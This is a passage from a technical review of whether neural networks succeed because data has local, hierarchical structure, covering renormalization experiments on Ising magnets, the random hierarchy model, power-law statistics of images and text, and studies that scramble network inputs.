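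Mehta and Schwab trained the network with a penalty on large weights, which they made strong enough to prevent every spin from connecting to every other. That explains why each hidden spin used few visible spins. But the penalty applies equally to near and distant spins, so the preference for neighbours must have come from the data. This preference is good evidence for one part of the argument from physics, because it shows that a fully connected network can learn local connectivity from data with local dependence. It is weaker evidence for renormalization, since any method that groups strongly correlated variables would probably find similar patches.

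De Mello Koch and colleagues compared the patches with block averaging. They trained a stack with layers of 1,024, 256 and 64 spins on 30,000 samples near the critical temperature, then measured how strongly each hidden spin correlated with each visible one. In both methods, hidden spins correlated strongly with visible spins around a single location, and these correlations fell off with distance in a similar way. In a larger network, with 2,304 visible spins, some hidden spins responded to several separate patches, which never happens with block averaging.

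In a Caltech bachelor's thesis, *A Deep Dive into the Connections Between the Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, Taylor (2023) examined what each network layer learned from grids of 64 by 64 spins. The first layer learned local patches. Only about half of the second layer's patches and a quarter of the third's were local by a strict test, which used the greatest distance between any two spins in a patch. The patches looked more local by average distance, because most of the spins in a patch were close together and a few were far away.

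Taylor also found almost no locality in the weights between one hidden layer and the next. That isn't surprising, because the hidden spins have no positions. We could renumber them in any order and the machine would work the same way. To see whether a hidden spin is local, we have to trace its connections back to the original grid.

### Flows in the wrong direction

A stronger test is whether the network changes the magnet's parameters as renormalization does. Each coarse-graining step makes a magnet above its critical temperature look hotter and one below it look colder, so the renormalization flow moves away from the critical temperature in both directions. The magnet looks the same at every scale only at the critical temperature, which is about 2.27 in the usual units.

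Iso and colleagues trained single machines on a grid of 10 by 10 spins, using 1,000 samples at each of 25 temperatures from 0 to 6. They then gave a trained machine a new sample, from which it produced a hidden pattern and a reconstruction. They fed the reconstruction back in and repeated this up to 1,000 times. A separate network, trained with labels, estimated the temperature along the way.

The flow ran towards the critical temperature, whereas renormalization moves away from it. Samples from temperature 0 got there after several rounds, and samples from temperature 6 after about 50. The machine had received no information about a critical temperature, and the result was the same when Iso and colleagues left out the two training temperatures closest to it. They conjecture that critical samples are stable because these samples contain clusters of every size, and so have the features of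 all the other temperatures.

Where the flow ended also depended on the training. A machine trained only on temperatures from 4 to 6 drove every sample towards high temperatures, and one trained only on temperature 0 drove them towards low ones. With 225 hidden spins instead of 64, a machine trained on the full range continued past the critical temperature to higher ones, perhaps because it had learned too much of the noise in the hot samples. A physical renormalization flow depends only on the magnet and the method of coarse-graining. The learned flow also keeps all 100 spins throughout, so it is better described as repeated reconstruction than as coarse-graining.

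Still, the samples it produces are partly right. At the critical temperature, the correlation between two quantities at a distance r falls off as r^(−2Δ), much as correlations in photographs follow power laws. For the spins themselves, Δ is 1/8, so the distance has to increase 16-fold to halve the correlation. For the local energy, Δ is 1, so doubling the distance cuts the correlation to a quarter. When De Mello Koch and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1.2 million training samples, the learned flow reproduced the exponent for the spins, which reflects the large-scale pattern, but its estimates of the exponent for the energy, which reflects finer structure, never settled on a value. Ordinary simulated samples on a 9 by 9 grid gave 1.01 for the energy, so the small grid doesn't explain the failure.

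Stacked machines resemble renormalization more closely, since each layer has fewer spins than the last, but their temperatures don't change as they would under renormalization either. In the same study, successive rounds of block averaging gave temperatures of about 2.3, 4.8 and 11, roughly doubling each time. In a stack of three machines given critical samples, the temperature jumped to a high value early on and then stopped changing. With hotter samples, the third layer was colder than the second.

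Taylor compared the layers using another exponent, ν, which describes how quickly the range of correlations grows as the magnet approaches its critical temperature. For this magnet, ν is exactly 1.

| Layer | ν from block averaging | ν from the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.98 | 1.17 |
| Second | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Third | 0.97 | 0 |

The individual numbers aren't very reliable, since the directly simulated grids Taylor used for comparison gave values as high as 1.93. But the zero reflects a more basic failure, because the correlations in the third layer had almost no range. This could be partly because it is difficult to assign positions to hidden spins, and misplacing them would make the correlations seem shorter-ranged than they are.

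If networks learn blocks because the interactions are local, then longer-range interactions should make the blocks less distinct. *Short sighted deep learning* (de Mello Koch et al., 2020) tests this with a magnet in which every pair of spins interacts with a strength of 1/r³. The flow from a single machine no longer settled at the critical temperature, which is about 7.7 for this magnet. It settled near 6 when started from temperature 0, and fell to 3.75 when started from the critical temperature. In a stack of three machines, the patches were scattered and didn't grow from layer to layer, although block averaging of the same samples still gave compact patches. The temperature fell from about 12.5 in the first layer to just above 7.5 in the later ones, while block averaging raised it from 6.25 to 7.5.

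*Short sighted deep learning* suggests that the machines had more trouble detecting locality because the interactions fade gradually instead of stopping at the nearest neighbour. That fits the argument from physics, but the range of the interactions wasn't the only difference from the earlier magnet experiments. The single machine trained on 2,000 samples per temperature instead of 20,000, and the stack learned a 64 by 64 grid from as many samples as the earlier stack had for a 32 by 32 grid. Isolating the effect of locality would require varying only the range of the interactions.

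### Renormalizing the learning process

More recent theories apply renormalization to learning itself. They coarse-grain the set of functions that a network might learn, and "scale" refers to how many examples the network needs to learn a function.

The kernel method of Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart shows how this can work. It learns about one wave per example, so with 100 examples it learns only the 100 or so slowest waves. The faster waves still affect the answers in the training data, but because the training inputs are random, their combined effect looks like random noise. A theorist can therefore average over the fast waves, which leaves a simpler problem with about 100 waves and some added noise. If the k-th wave contributes 1/k² to the variance of the target, the added noise has a variance of about 0.01 with 100 examples and about 0.001 with 1,000.

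Going from 1,000 waves to 100 is a renormalization step. Parameters such as the noise level change in the process, so a theorist can ask which of them are relevant, and perhaps explain why very different networks improve with more data in similar ways. The step takes place in the theorist's calculation, not between two layers of the network, and it works for a network with one hidden layer and for inputs that have no spatial arrangement. So a successful theory of this kind wouldn't show that layers correspond to scales in an image, and the mismatches in the Ising experiments don't count against such a theory.

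## Artificial data with a built-in hierarchy

A magnet has structure at every scale, but physicists can coarse-grain it in many ways, so there is no single correct set of hidden variables for a network to find. For photographs, nobody knows the hidden variables. Some researchers therefore train networks on artificial data generated from a hierarchy they designed. Because they know every intermediate step, they can check whether a network has recovered it, and they can change one property of the data while keeping the rest fixed.

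### The random hierarchy model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, a classification task in which each input is generated from a label in L steps. The first step replaces the label with a group of s symbols. Each later step replaces every symbol with s symbols from a lower-level vocabulary, so the finished input has d = s^L symbols. Each vocabulary has v symbols. Every label or symbol has m groups that can replace it, called synonyms, and the generator picks one at random each time. The rules are chosen at random once and then stay fixed. No two symbols share a group, so anyone who knows the rules can work backwards from the input to the label.

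A small example has two labels, three hidden symbols (A, B and C) and three visible ones (x, y and z):

- A cat becomes AB or BC, and a dog becomes BA or CC.
- A becomes xy or zx, B becomes xx or yz, and C becomes zz or yx.

To generate a cat, we might pick BC, then yz for B and yx for C, which gives the input yzyx. Each label can produce eight inputs, so there are 16 in all. The network receives only inputs and labels, so it has to learn that yz and xx mean the same thing.

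### Finding synonyms by counting

Suppose we look only at the first pair in each input and count how often it comes from a cat.

| First pair | Share of cats | Hidden symbol |
|---|---|---|
| xy or zx | 100% | A |
| xx or yz | 50% | B |
| zz or yx | 0% | C |

The pairs xy and zx look different, but they have the same share of cats because the label affects the first pair only through the hidden symbol. Grouping pairs with the same share of cats recovers the hidden symbols. Once we replace each pair with its hidden symbol, the input is two symbols long and there are four cases left to learn. With more levels, we would repeat the procedure, and each round would shorten the input by a factor of s.

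In practice, a learner can only estimate these shares from a limited number of examples. Cagnetta and colleagues worked out how many it needs by comparing the signal with the noise. There are m^L routes from a label down to a given position in the input, since each of the L steps offers m choices. These routes lead to mv possible groups, so a label reaches each group by m^L/(mv) routes on average. The rules are random, so the actual number varies, typically by a fraction √(mv/m^L) of the average. This variation is the signal that distinguishes one hidden symbol from another. Now suppose there are n_c labels and P examples. About P/(n_c m v) of the examples have a given label and a given group at that position, so the sampling noise is about √(n_c m v/P). The signal and the noise are equal when

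P ≈ n_c m^L

With eight labels, eight symbols in each vocabulary, eight synonyms per symbol, groups of two and three levels, the input is eight symbols long and the formula gives 4,096 examples. With that many examples, the signal and the noise are both about 35%. The number of possible inputs is n_c m^((d−1)/(s−1)), or about 16.8 million, so memorizing them all would take about 4,100 times as many examples. A fourth level would multiply the number of examples given by the formula by eight, but it would square the number of possible inputs. In this setting, the number of examples needed grows only as d³, where d is the input length, so there is no curse of dimensionality.

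Ordinary gradient descent can do this counting. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer that receives a single group from each input. The first training step changes the network's response to a group by an amount that depends only on how often the group occurs with each label. For any given label, synonyms occur equally often, so with enough examples the network responds to them in the same way.

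### What trained networks do

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks whose filters each covered exactly one group, with one hidden layer for each level of the data. They counted a task as learned when the error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. As they varied the number of labels (n_c), synonyms (m) and levels (L), the number of training examples needed closely followed n_c m^L. Networks with a single hidden layer, which they tested on two-level data, needed training examples in proportion to the number of possible inputs.

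The study measured how much the output of each layer in the convolutional networks changed when groups were swapped for synonyms, relative to the difference between two unrelated inputs. This sensitivity dropped at about the same training-set size as the error. From the second layer on, outputs became insensitive to swaps at the lowest level of the data, and from the third layer on, also to swaps at the next level. This happened for all levels at about the same training-set size, which fits the counting argument because the lowest level is the hardest to learn. Once the network has learned it, the remaining task has one fewer level and needs only 1/m as many examples.

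Deep fully connected networks also learned the task, although nothing in their design indicated which symbols formed a group. They needed about s^L times as many examples, or eight times as many in the three-level case above. The right connections are not enough, however, if the network can't learn new features. When Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with perfectly matched filters in a way that barely moved the weights, the networks failed, and their error remained substantial even with nearly all the possible inputs as training data.

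Cagnetta and colleagues also used the formula to estimate how many training examples CIFAR-10 requires. With ten classes, three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, it gives between about 1,000 and 30,000, which is comparable to what modern networks need. This agreement is weak evidence, because nobody has measured the number of levels or synonyms in photographs, and five levels with 15 synonyms would give 7.6 million.

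### Parts that can move

In the basic model, every part has a fixed position, but a cat's ear can be a few pixels higher in one photograph than in another. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) adds blank symbols to allow for this. Each meaningful symbol shares a small block with s₀ blanks and can occupy any position in it. Blanks produce only more blanks at the next level.

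Movable parts make weight sharing much more useful. In the one-step analysis of the basic model, it gave no benefit, because averaging over positions weakens the signal and the noise equally. With blanks, a locally connected network without weight sharing needs about (s₀+1)^L times as many examples as it does without them, since each of its input weights usually receives a blank. For a convolutional network, the measured factor is only (s₀+1)², however many levels there are. With two blanks per block and four levels, these factors are 81 and 9. Tomasini and Wyart could explain only the first formula.

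Tomasini and Wyart also found that networks learned to ignore small shifts and synonym swaps at the same number of training examples. This could explain why the networks least sensitive to smooth deformations of real images tend to have the lowest error on CIFAR-10. They could not test whether networks less sensitive to synonym swaps also have lower error on real images, because they had no procedure for swapping synonyms in a photograph.

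### Learning without labels

Language models learn from text alone, by predicting missing or upcoming words. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) created a similar task with the random hierarchy model in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, training networks to predict the last symbol of each sequence from the others.

The correlation between the last symbol and another one depends on how far up the tree their closest common ancestor is. Each additional level divides the correlation by m, so detecting it takes m² times as many examples. With three levels, 32 symbols, eight synonyms and groups of two, the formula gives thresholds of about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million examples. When Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers on these data, the error fell in steps at roughly the predicted numbers of examples. Convolutional networks developed representations of deeper hidden symbols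 at the corresponding thresholds.

Predicting the last symbol from the others requires the symbols to depend on one another, but classification does not. In the earlier example with eight labels, every possible sequence of eight symbols occurs equally often, so the other symbols give no information about the last one. A deep network can still learn the labels from about 4,000 examples because the target function has a hierarchy.

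Cagnetta and Wyart tested one consequence on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia. In the Shakespeare text, correlations between characters fall off roughly as the distance to the power −1.4. Doubling the distance at which correlations are detectable should therefore take about seven times as many examples. Networks given only a short stretch of text stopped improving at about the training-set sizes this predicts. The test supports the link between correlations and the amount of data needed, but the prediction would be the same whatever caused the correlations.

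More recent work uses natural text instead of an artificial grammar. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted how fast the error of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style language models falls as the training data grow. Their formula has no adjustable parameters and uses two measured properties of the text: how correlations between tokens decay with distance, and how uncertainty about the next token decreases with longer context. A hierarchy may explain why text has these properties, but the formula doesn't assume one.

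Predicting raw symbols is also an inefficient way to learn a hierarchy. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, analysed a method that identifies synonymous groups of symbols by the symbols that tend to occur in neighbouring groups, replaces synonymous groups with the same new symbol, and repeats the procedure on the shorter sequence. Each round is as easy as the first, because the method always compares symbols that are close together in the tree.

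They proved that, up to constant and logarithmic factors, about vm³ examples are enough for any number of levels, whereas predicting raw symbols takes about vm^(L+1). The count for raw symbols is lower than Cagnetta and Wyart's thresholds imply for deep trees, because a network can use the hidden symbols it has already found as context. With 32 symbols and eight synonyms, the new method needs about 16,000 examples, while predicting raw symbols takes about a million for four levels and 67 million for six. The proof is for a clustering algorithm, but the number of examples needed by a neural network that Korchinski and colleagues trained by gradient descent grew in the same way with m. Without labels, neither the algorithm nor the network can learn which top-level groups belong to the same class.

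Diffusion models can learn these grammars too. Favero showed that the number of examples they need grows polynomially with the input length, and also looked for signs of a similar hierarchy in diffusion models trained on real images.

### A proof for deep networks

The original formula for classification came from a signal-to-noise argument and experiments. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved that gradient descent can train a deep convolutional network on such data with about m^L examples, ignoring smaller factors.

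Their method trains one layer at a time, starting with the one closest to the input. Each layer learns to predict the label from only the first group at its level. Lower layers can't do this well, but their best prediction is a list of label probabilities that is the same for all synonyms. The next layer can therefore use this list in place of the hidden symbol. Ren and colleagues show that the errors stay under control as the layers are stacked.

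The proof assumes that the designer knows the group size and has wired the network to match. It also requires groups that aren't synonyms to differ enough in their correlation with the label, which Ren and colleagues verified for certain random rules. The proof doesn't cover training all the layers together, as engineers usually do. It also doesn't show that shallow networks must fail, and the evidence for that is still heuristic and experimental. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves that networks can learn much deeper hierarchies, but its training algorithm also receives the correct intermediate results, as Ren and colleagues point out.

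### Locality, hierarchy or correlation

The table applies the classification results to the example with eight labels and three levels. Its figures are extrapolations from formulas and from experiments at various settings.

| Method and data | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Memorizing every input | 16.8 million |
| One hidden layer | A fixed share of 16.8 million |
| Deep, fully connected | About 33,000 |
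| Deep, with filters that match the groups | About 4,100 |
| The same network, but no correlation between groups and labels | More than 15 million |

Local connectivity accounts for the difference between 33,000 and 4,100. It helps here because the model puts the members of each group next to one another and the designer has matched the filters to the groups. If we shuffled the positions in the same way for every input, a fully connected network would do just as well. As with other compositional functions, the small size of each group matters, not whether its members are neighbours.

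Locality may give a larger advantage over transformers. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and Sclocchi (2025) found that convolutional networks improve faster than transformers as the training data grow. But the convolutional networks had both local connectivity and weight sharing, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

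The much larger saving, from millions of examples to thousands, requires a deep network and hierarchical data, but these are not enough. Cagnetta and colleagues showed this by choosing rules that made every group equally common under every label, at every level. The data still had a tree structure and groups of neighbouring symbols, but deep convolutional networks with matching filters did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The simplest case, in which a cat becomes AB or BA and a dog becomes AA or BB, is the parity problem.

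*Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions* (2025) gives a more general reason for caution. It proves that functions built by repeatedly combining separate, independent inputs in nonlinear ways are sensitive to noise, so small random changes to the input tend to change the answer. This sensitivity limits how efficiently networks can learn such functions when the labels may not fit them exactly. Even in the random hierarchy model, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of levels, which is manageable only because the input length does too.

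Correlation with the label is therefore essential, and random rules in this model almost always produce it, because they rarely spread the groups perfectly evenly. With eight symbols, eight synonyms and groups of two, the chance that a random set of rules gives a perfectly even spread at a given level is about 1 in 10^32. This is some reason to expect useful correlations in natural data, although the rules of nature aren't drawn at random from all possible rules.

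The model gives much weaker support to the claim that the hierarchy comes from physics. Its rules are arbitrary lookup tables with no energy, motion or physical space. The tree has the same shape for every input, all synonyms are equally likely, and no group is ambiguous. Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledge that real text violates all three assumptions. In photographs, a dark patch could be an eye or a nostril, and one animal can hide part of another, so finding the hidden cause of a small patch often requires looking at its surroundings.

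The argument from physics leads from local dynamics to a layered network only if the data come from a generative process with few steps, each local and easy to undo. The random hierarchy model has these properties by construction. Experiments with it show that a network can learn from such a process if the parts also correlate with the label, but they don't show that light, fur and cameras produce photographs this way.

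## Measurements of images and text

The simplest way to look for local structure in photographs or prose is to measure how strongly two pixels or two letters depend on each other at a given distance. Researchers have done this for decades and found dependence at surprisingly long distances. The implications are less clear, because distant pixels can be correlated even if each pixel depends directly only on its neighbors.

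### Photographs of a wood

Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, analysed 70 photographs of trees, rocks and a stream in New Jersey, each cropped to 256 by 256 pixels. They took the logarithm of each pixel's brightness and computed the power spectrum, which measures how much of the variation comes from patterns of each spatial frequency k (the number of light and dark cycles per degree of view). They found

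S(k) = A/k^(2−η)

with η = 0.19, over frequencies that differed by a factor of about 300. Doubling the frequency therefore cuts the power by a factor of 3.5. If the pixels were independent, the power would be the same at every frequency.

With this spectrum, the correlation between two points falls off as the distance to the power −0.19, apart from a constant. The distance has to grow about 38-fold for this correlation to halve. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) traces the first reports of such power laws to 1987 and describes them as remarkably robust across collections of varied pictures.

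Ruderman and Bialek also averaged the pixels in blocks of up to 32 by 32, much as a physicist coarse-grains a magnet. Apart from an overall change in contrast, the histogram of the averages had the same shape at every block size, with very bright and very dark values more common than in a Gaussian. If only nearby pixels were correlated, averages of about a thousand pixels would be nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem, so the correlations must extend much further. Ruderman and Bialek compared this to a physical system at its critical point.

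These histograms rule out a quadratic Hamiltonian for the raw pixels, which would always give a Gaussian distribution. But when Ruderman and Bialek subtracted the average of the surrounding 5 by 5 pixels from each value and divided by the standard deviation of those pixels, the histogram became nearly Gaussian. Much of the departure from a Gaussian therefore comes from contrast that varies across the image. With a hidden variable for the local contrast, the rest of the Hamiltonian might be close to quadratic, although we can't establish that for whole images from histograms of single values.

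### What slow decay can show

Local interactions can produce correlations that decay slowly with distance. Only neighbouring spins interact in an Ising magnet, yet at its critical temperature its power spectrum is proportional to 1/k^1.75, close to the 1/k^1.81 of the woodland photographs.

Slowly decaying correlations don't prove that interactions are local either. A Gaussian distribution can have the same power spectrum as the critical magnet, and so the same correlations between pairs of points. But its Hamiltonian couples every pair directly, with a strength that falls off as distance to the power −3.75, while the magnet's Hamiltonian couples only neighbours. We therefore can't determine from the power spectrum alone whether photographs have a local Hamiltonian.

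### Objects in front of other objects

In 1997 Ruderman proposed an explanation for the power law that involves no interaction between pixels. In the model, as Batterman and Woodward describe it, cardboard cut-outs, each painted a random shade of grey, fall at random places on the ground until they cover it. Two points have related shades only if they show the same cut-out, so the correlation at distance x is proportional to P_same(x), the probability that two points that far apart show the same cut-out.

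To find this probability, consider the topmost cut-out that covers at least one of the two points. They show the same cut-out only if it covers both. If a newly dropped cut-out covers both points with probability p₂ and exactly one with probability p₁, then

P_same = p₂/(p₁ + p₂)

Suppose all the cut-outs are squares with sides of 10 pixels, lined up with the picture, and the two points are x pixels apart in the same row. The formula gives (10 − x)/(10 + x), which is 82% for adjacent pixels, 33% at a distance of 5 and zero from 10 onwards. If the sizes instead follow a power law, there are always some cut-outs large enough to cover two distant points, and the correlation follows a power law too. The apparent size of an object in a photograph depends on its real size and its distance from the camera.

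Balboa, Tyler and Grzywacz doubt that the sizes matter so much. In *Occlusions contribute to scaling in natural images*, they hypothesize instead that pictures have power-law spectra because they contain sharp edges, and the spectrum of an edge itself falls off as 1/k². According to *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012), they simulated cut-outs with an exponential distribution of sizes, for which Ruderman had predicted no power law, and found a spectrum very close to a power law. The 2012 paper also notes that mammograms have power-law spectra, usually steeper ones, although X-rays pass through tissue and so nothing in a mammogram hides what is behind it. Processes with very different physics can evidently produce similar spectra.

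The cut-outs also show that projecting a scene onto a picture can break local dependence. Suppose a tree trunk stands in front of a grey hill. The shade of the hill to the left of the trunk helps us predict the shade to the right, even if we already know every pixel of the trunk. A neighbourhood wider than the trunk would include both parts of the hill, but if objects come in all sizes, no fixed neighbourhood is always wide enough.

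These long-distance relationships matter in real pictures. *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion* (2010) calculates the probability that two separate pieces of boundary belong to the same physical contour. Estimates of this probability from natural images predict people's judgements about which pieces belong together.

Occlusion is therefore a problem for the claim that pixels have a local Hamiltonian. It is less of a problem for the argument about undoing a generative process, since we can describe the picture simply using hidden variables. Given the outline, shade and depth of every cut-out, we can work out each pixel separately. The hard part is inferring the cut-outs from the pixels, and we can't tell from the power law how hard that is.

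### The datasets that networks learn from

Regularities similar to those in the woodland photographs also appear in datasets used for training. Levi and Oz (2023), in *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, studied handwritten digits, items of clothing, faces and two collections of small photographs. For each dataset they computed the covariance matrix, which describes how every pair of pixels varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are patterns of pixels whose variations are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance of one pattern.

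After roughly the first ten patterns, the variance of the i-th largest pattern fell as i^(−1−α), with α no higher than ½ in any of the datasets. For the clothing images α was about ¼, so doubling i reduced the variance by a factor of 2.4. Independent noise would give α = −1, which means the variance would be the same for every i. When Levi and Oz added increasing amounts of noise to the clothing images, α fell steadily from about ¼ to −1.

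These spectra can't be used to test locality because, as Levi and Oz point out, the matrix does not include spatial information. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way would leave the eigenvalues unchanged.

*The Universal Statistical Structure and Scaling Laws of Chaos and Turbulence* (Levi and Oz, 2023), a second study by the same physicists, makes it even clearer that the exponent is not a sign of local dynamics. They analysed pictures of simulated fluids. Some of the fluids were slightly compressible, so pressure took time to spread and each bit of fluid directly affected only its surroundings. In turbulent flow α was about −⅔, well outside the range for photographs. Snapshots from before turbulence had developed had several exponents instead of one, although the equations were the same.

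Batterman and Woodward instead take the difference between the image spectra and those of independent noise as a sign that classifying these images requires correlations among more than two pixels. But Levi and Oz reproduced the image spectra, apart from the largest eigenvalues, with artificial Gaussian data. A Gaussian distribution has no structure beyond its averages and pair correlations, so the spectra can't be evidence of correlations among more than two pixels.

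Batterman and Woodward's other evidence is more direct. Working with the mathematician Stephan Wojtowytsch, they converted the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection to pure black and white. For each digit, they measured how often two pixels a given distance and direction apart were both white. They then added a third pixel, 4 pixels from the first along one axis and 8 along the other, and measured how often all three were white. Digits such as 4 and 7 were easier to tell apart in the three-pixel plots than in the two-pixel plots.

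Measuring a third pixel can help distinguish a 6 from a 9. If the 9 is exactly the 6 turned upside down, every pair of white pixels in one has a matching pair in the other with the same separation, so the two-point measurements are identical. But a triangle formed by three white pixels in the 6 appears upside down in the 9, so the three-point measurements can differ.

These measurements average over all positions. A classifier that uses pixel positions can detect that a 6 has more ink in the lower half without using correlations. The need for three pixels may therefore come partly from discarding position. Batterman and Woodward also compared averages over whole classes by eye, and didn't measure how accurately either kind of correlation would classify individual digits. They expect similar results for photographs but give no measurements.

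Batterman and Woodward think that networks find high-order correlations, and they cite work by Maria Refinetti, Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt as support. In those experiments, networks trained on artificial versions of the CIFAR photographs seemed to learn averages and pair correlations first and more complicated statistics later. Batterman and Woodward call these results somewhat preliminary. Even if the results hold in general, a correlation among many pixels is local only if the pixels are close together.

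### Letters at a distance

Letters have no brightness to multiply and average, so researchers measure their dependence by mutual information. This is the number of bits that one symbol provides, on average, about another:

I(X,Y) = Σ P(a,b) log₂ [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of possible values a and b. If the symbols are independent, every logarithm is zero, so the mutual information is zero. For two fair coins that agree 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

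Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, proved that the mutual information between two symbols of a Markov chain decays exponentially with the distance between them, unless the chain can get trapped in some of its states or cycles forever. Even in those cases, it can't decay as a power law. The same is true of hidden Markov models, in which an unseen chain produces the visible symbols. But some grammars that build a sequence as a tree, as the random hierarchy model does, do give a power law.

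In a chain of coins where each coin matches the one before it with 90% probability, two coins 2^u places apart are separated by 2^u copying steps. In a tree where every coin is replaced by two new ones, each matching the old one with 90% probability, two coins about that far apart typically have a common ancestor u levels up, so only 2u copying steps separate them.

| Distance | Chain (bits) | Tree (bits, typical) |
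|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 64 | 3 × 10^−13 | 0.003 |
| About 1,000 | 10^−194 | 0.0001 |

In both cases, information decays exponentially with the number of steps. But the number of steps in the tree grows only as the logarithm of the distance, so information there decays as a power law of the distance.

Lin and Tegmark measured mutual information in English Wikipedia articles, English magazine articles and a collection of French texts, and found that it decayed roughly as a power law in all three. They found similar curves for a Bach partita and a human chromosome, and compared them with a row of spins from a critical Ising magnet, where mutual information falls as the distance to the power −½. Some of the long-range information in the texts seemed to come mostly from poems in the French sample and formatting code in Wikipedia, rather than from ordinary prose.

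These curves show that a chain with a short memory is a poor model of text. A chain with a longer memory could fit them, but would need far too many parameters. Lin and Tegmark calculate that even with four symbols, a table that depends on the previous thousand symbols would have more than 10^602 entries. A tree needs few parameters, and they suggest that this partly explains why deep networks are good at language.

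They also anticipated the objection that nothing in language corresponds to the short-range interactions of physics. They replied that the number of parameters in a general interaction among k neighbouring symbols grows exponentially with k. This is a reason to prefer simple models, but not specifically short-range ones. As with the microphone recording, long-range interactions need few parameters if they have a simple form. With an alphabet of 30 characters and a range of 100, pair interactions that depend on separation need about 90,000 parameters, while a general interaction needs at least 30^100.

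### From pairs of letters to blocks of text

*L2M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparing text to critical systems is misleading because the comparison considers only pairs of symbols. The paper instead measures how much information the first half of a passage provides about the second half.

The two measurements can disagree completely. If a sequence consists of one randomly chosen word repeated forever, any two words share all their information, however far apart they are, so by that measure the sequence has extreme long-range dependence. Yet each word only copies the one before it, and all we can learn about the second half of a passage from the first is which word is repeated, no matter how long the passage is.

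Nobody knows the true probability of a passage of English, so Chen and colleagues used large language models, such as the 405-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1, as a substitute. They estimated how much information the two halves of a passage share by comparing how well a model predicts the second half with and without the first. In books published before 1919 and in Wikipedia, the shared information grew as a power of the passage's length, over thousands of tokens. In one-dimensional critical systems, it grows only as the logarithm of the length. If the exponent were ½, as an early estimate on short passages suggested, lengthening a passage from 100 to 10,000 tokens would multiply the shared information by 10, whereas logarithmic growth would double it.

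This is evidence against strictly local dependence in text. When only neighbouring symbols interact, the two halves depend on each other only through the symbols at the cut, as in the earlier calculation of entanglement, so the information they share can't keep growing. The simple tree doesn't fit either. If we cut a balanced tree with a fixed vocabulary, the two sides are connected only through the hidden symbols above the cut. The number of these symbols grows as the logarithm of the length, so the information the two sides share can grow no faster than that.

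The statistical dependence between two letters decays with distance in a way that is compatible with a hierarchy, but real text has more long-range structure than a simple hierarchy can produce. This is unsurprising because the first half of a novel establishes names, events and a style that the second half can draw on, and a longer first half establishes more. A network therefore needs a memory that grows with the text. Transformers have one because they keep the keys and values of every earlier token. Chen and colleagues found that, in passages of 4,096 tokens, a small transformer and a network with a fixed-size memory predicted the early tokens about equally well, but the transformer predicted later ones better.

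The measurements cover only English and depend on how closely the language models approximate real text. Chen and colleagues think their method probably underestimates how fast the information grows.

### Do nearby words make a language easier to learn?

Text can have important long-range structure and still be mostly predictable from nearby words. Someya, Svete and colleagues tested whether this predictability affects learning in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025). They define m-local entropy as the average uncertainty about the next symbol given only the m − 1 symbols before it. When it is low, those few symbols are usually enough to predict the next one well.

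Researchers reordered the tokens in about 200,000 English sentences by fixed, reversible rules. Because the rules are reversible, each reordered language has exactly the same total uncertainty as English, but its local entropy can be different.

| Version of the text | 4-local entropy |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.92 |
| Reversed | 2.98 |
| Reordered within groups of three | 3.68 |
| Reordered within groups of seven | 4.03 |
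| Reordered across the whole sentence | 4.60 |

Someya and colleagues made 124 versions in all and trained two kinds of network on each, a transformer and an LSTM (a network that reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory). Networks trained on versions with higher local entropy were worse at predicting new sentences. The 4-local entropy accounted for about 92% of the variation in the networks' performance. The transformer showed nearly the same relationship as the LSTM, although the attention formula does not favour nearby tokens.

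Reordering a sentence also breaks up its phrases, so this experiment can't separate locality from hierarchy. A second experiment used artificial languages with no phrase structure, produced by 225 randomly generated finite automata. Local entropy again predicted how hard a language was to learn, which suggests that hierarchy isn't necessary for the effect. Someya and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and don't rule out other biases, including one towards hierarchical structure.

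Text supports locality in the weak sense that nearby words provide much of the information needed to predict a word, but it does not support the stricter claim that each word depends directly only on its neighbours. Even the weak version gives little support to the argument from physics, because no force or signal passes from one word on a page to the next. Linguists instead say that related words tend to stay close together because the limits of human memory make it hard to connect words that are far apart.

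## Experiments that scramble inputs or remove locality from the network

If a network does well because nearby inputs are related, scrambling the inputs should make it do worse. Removing its built-in preference for nearby inputs should also make it do worse, at least when training examples are scarce. Experiments with both changes show that locality is very useful for recognizing objects in photographs, but that a network can do well without having it built in.

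### Shuffled recordings

Alexander and colleagues, whose theorem links the accuracy of a tree-shaped network to the entanglement of its data, also ran experiments on ordinary networks. They used Speech Commands, a collection of short recordings of single words. Each recording was a row of 4,096 numbers, and the task was to tell "yes" from other words. They picked two positions at random, swapped the numbers there in every recording, and repeated this up to 4,000 times. 250 swaps move about 11% of the numbers, and 4,000 move about 86%.

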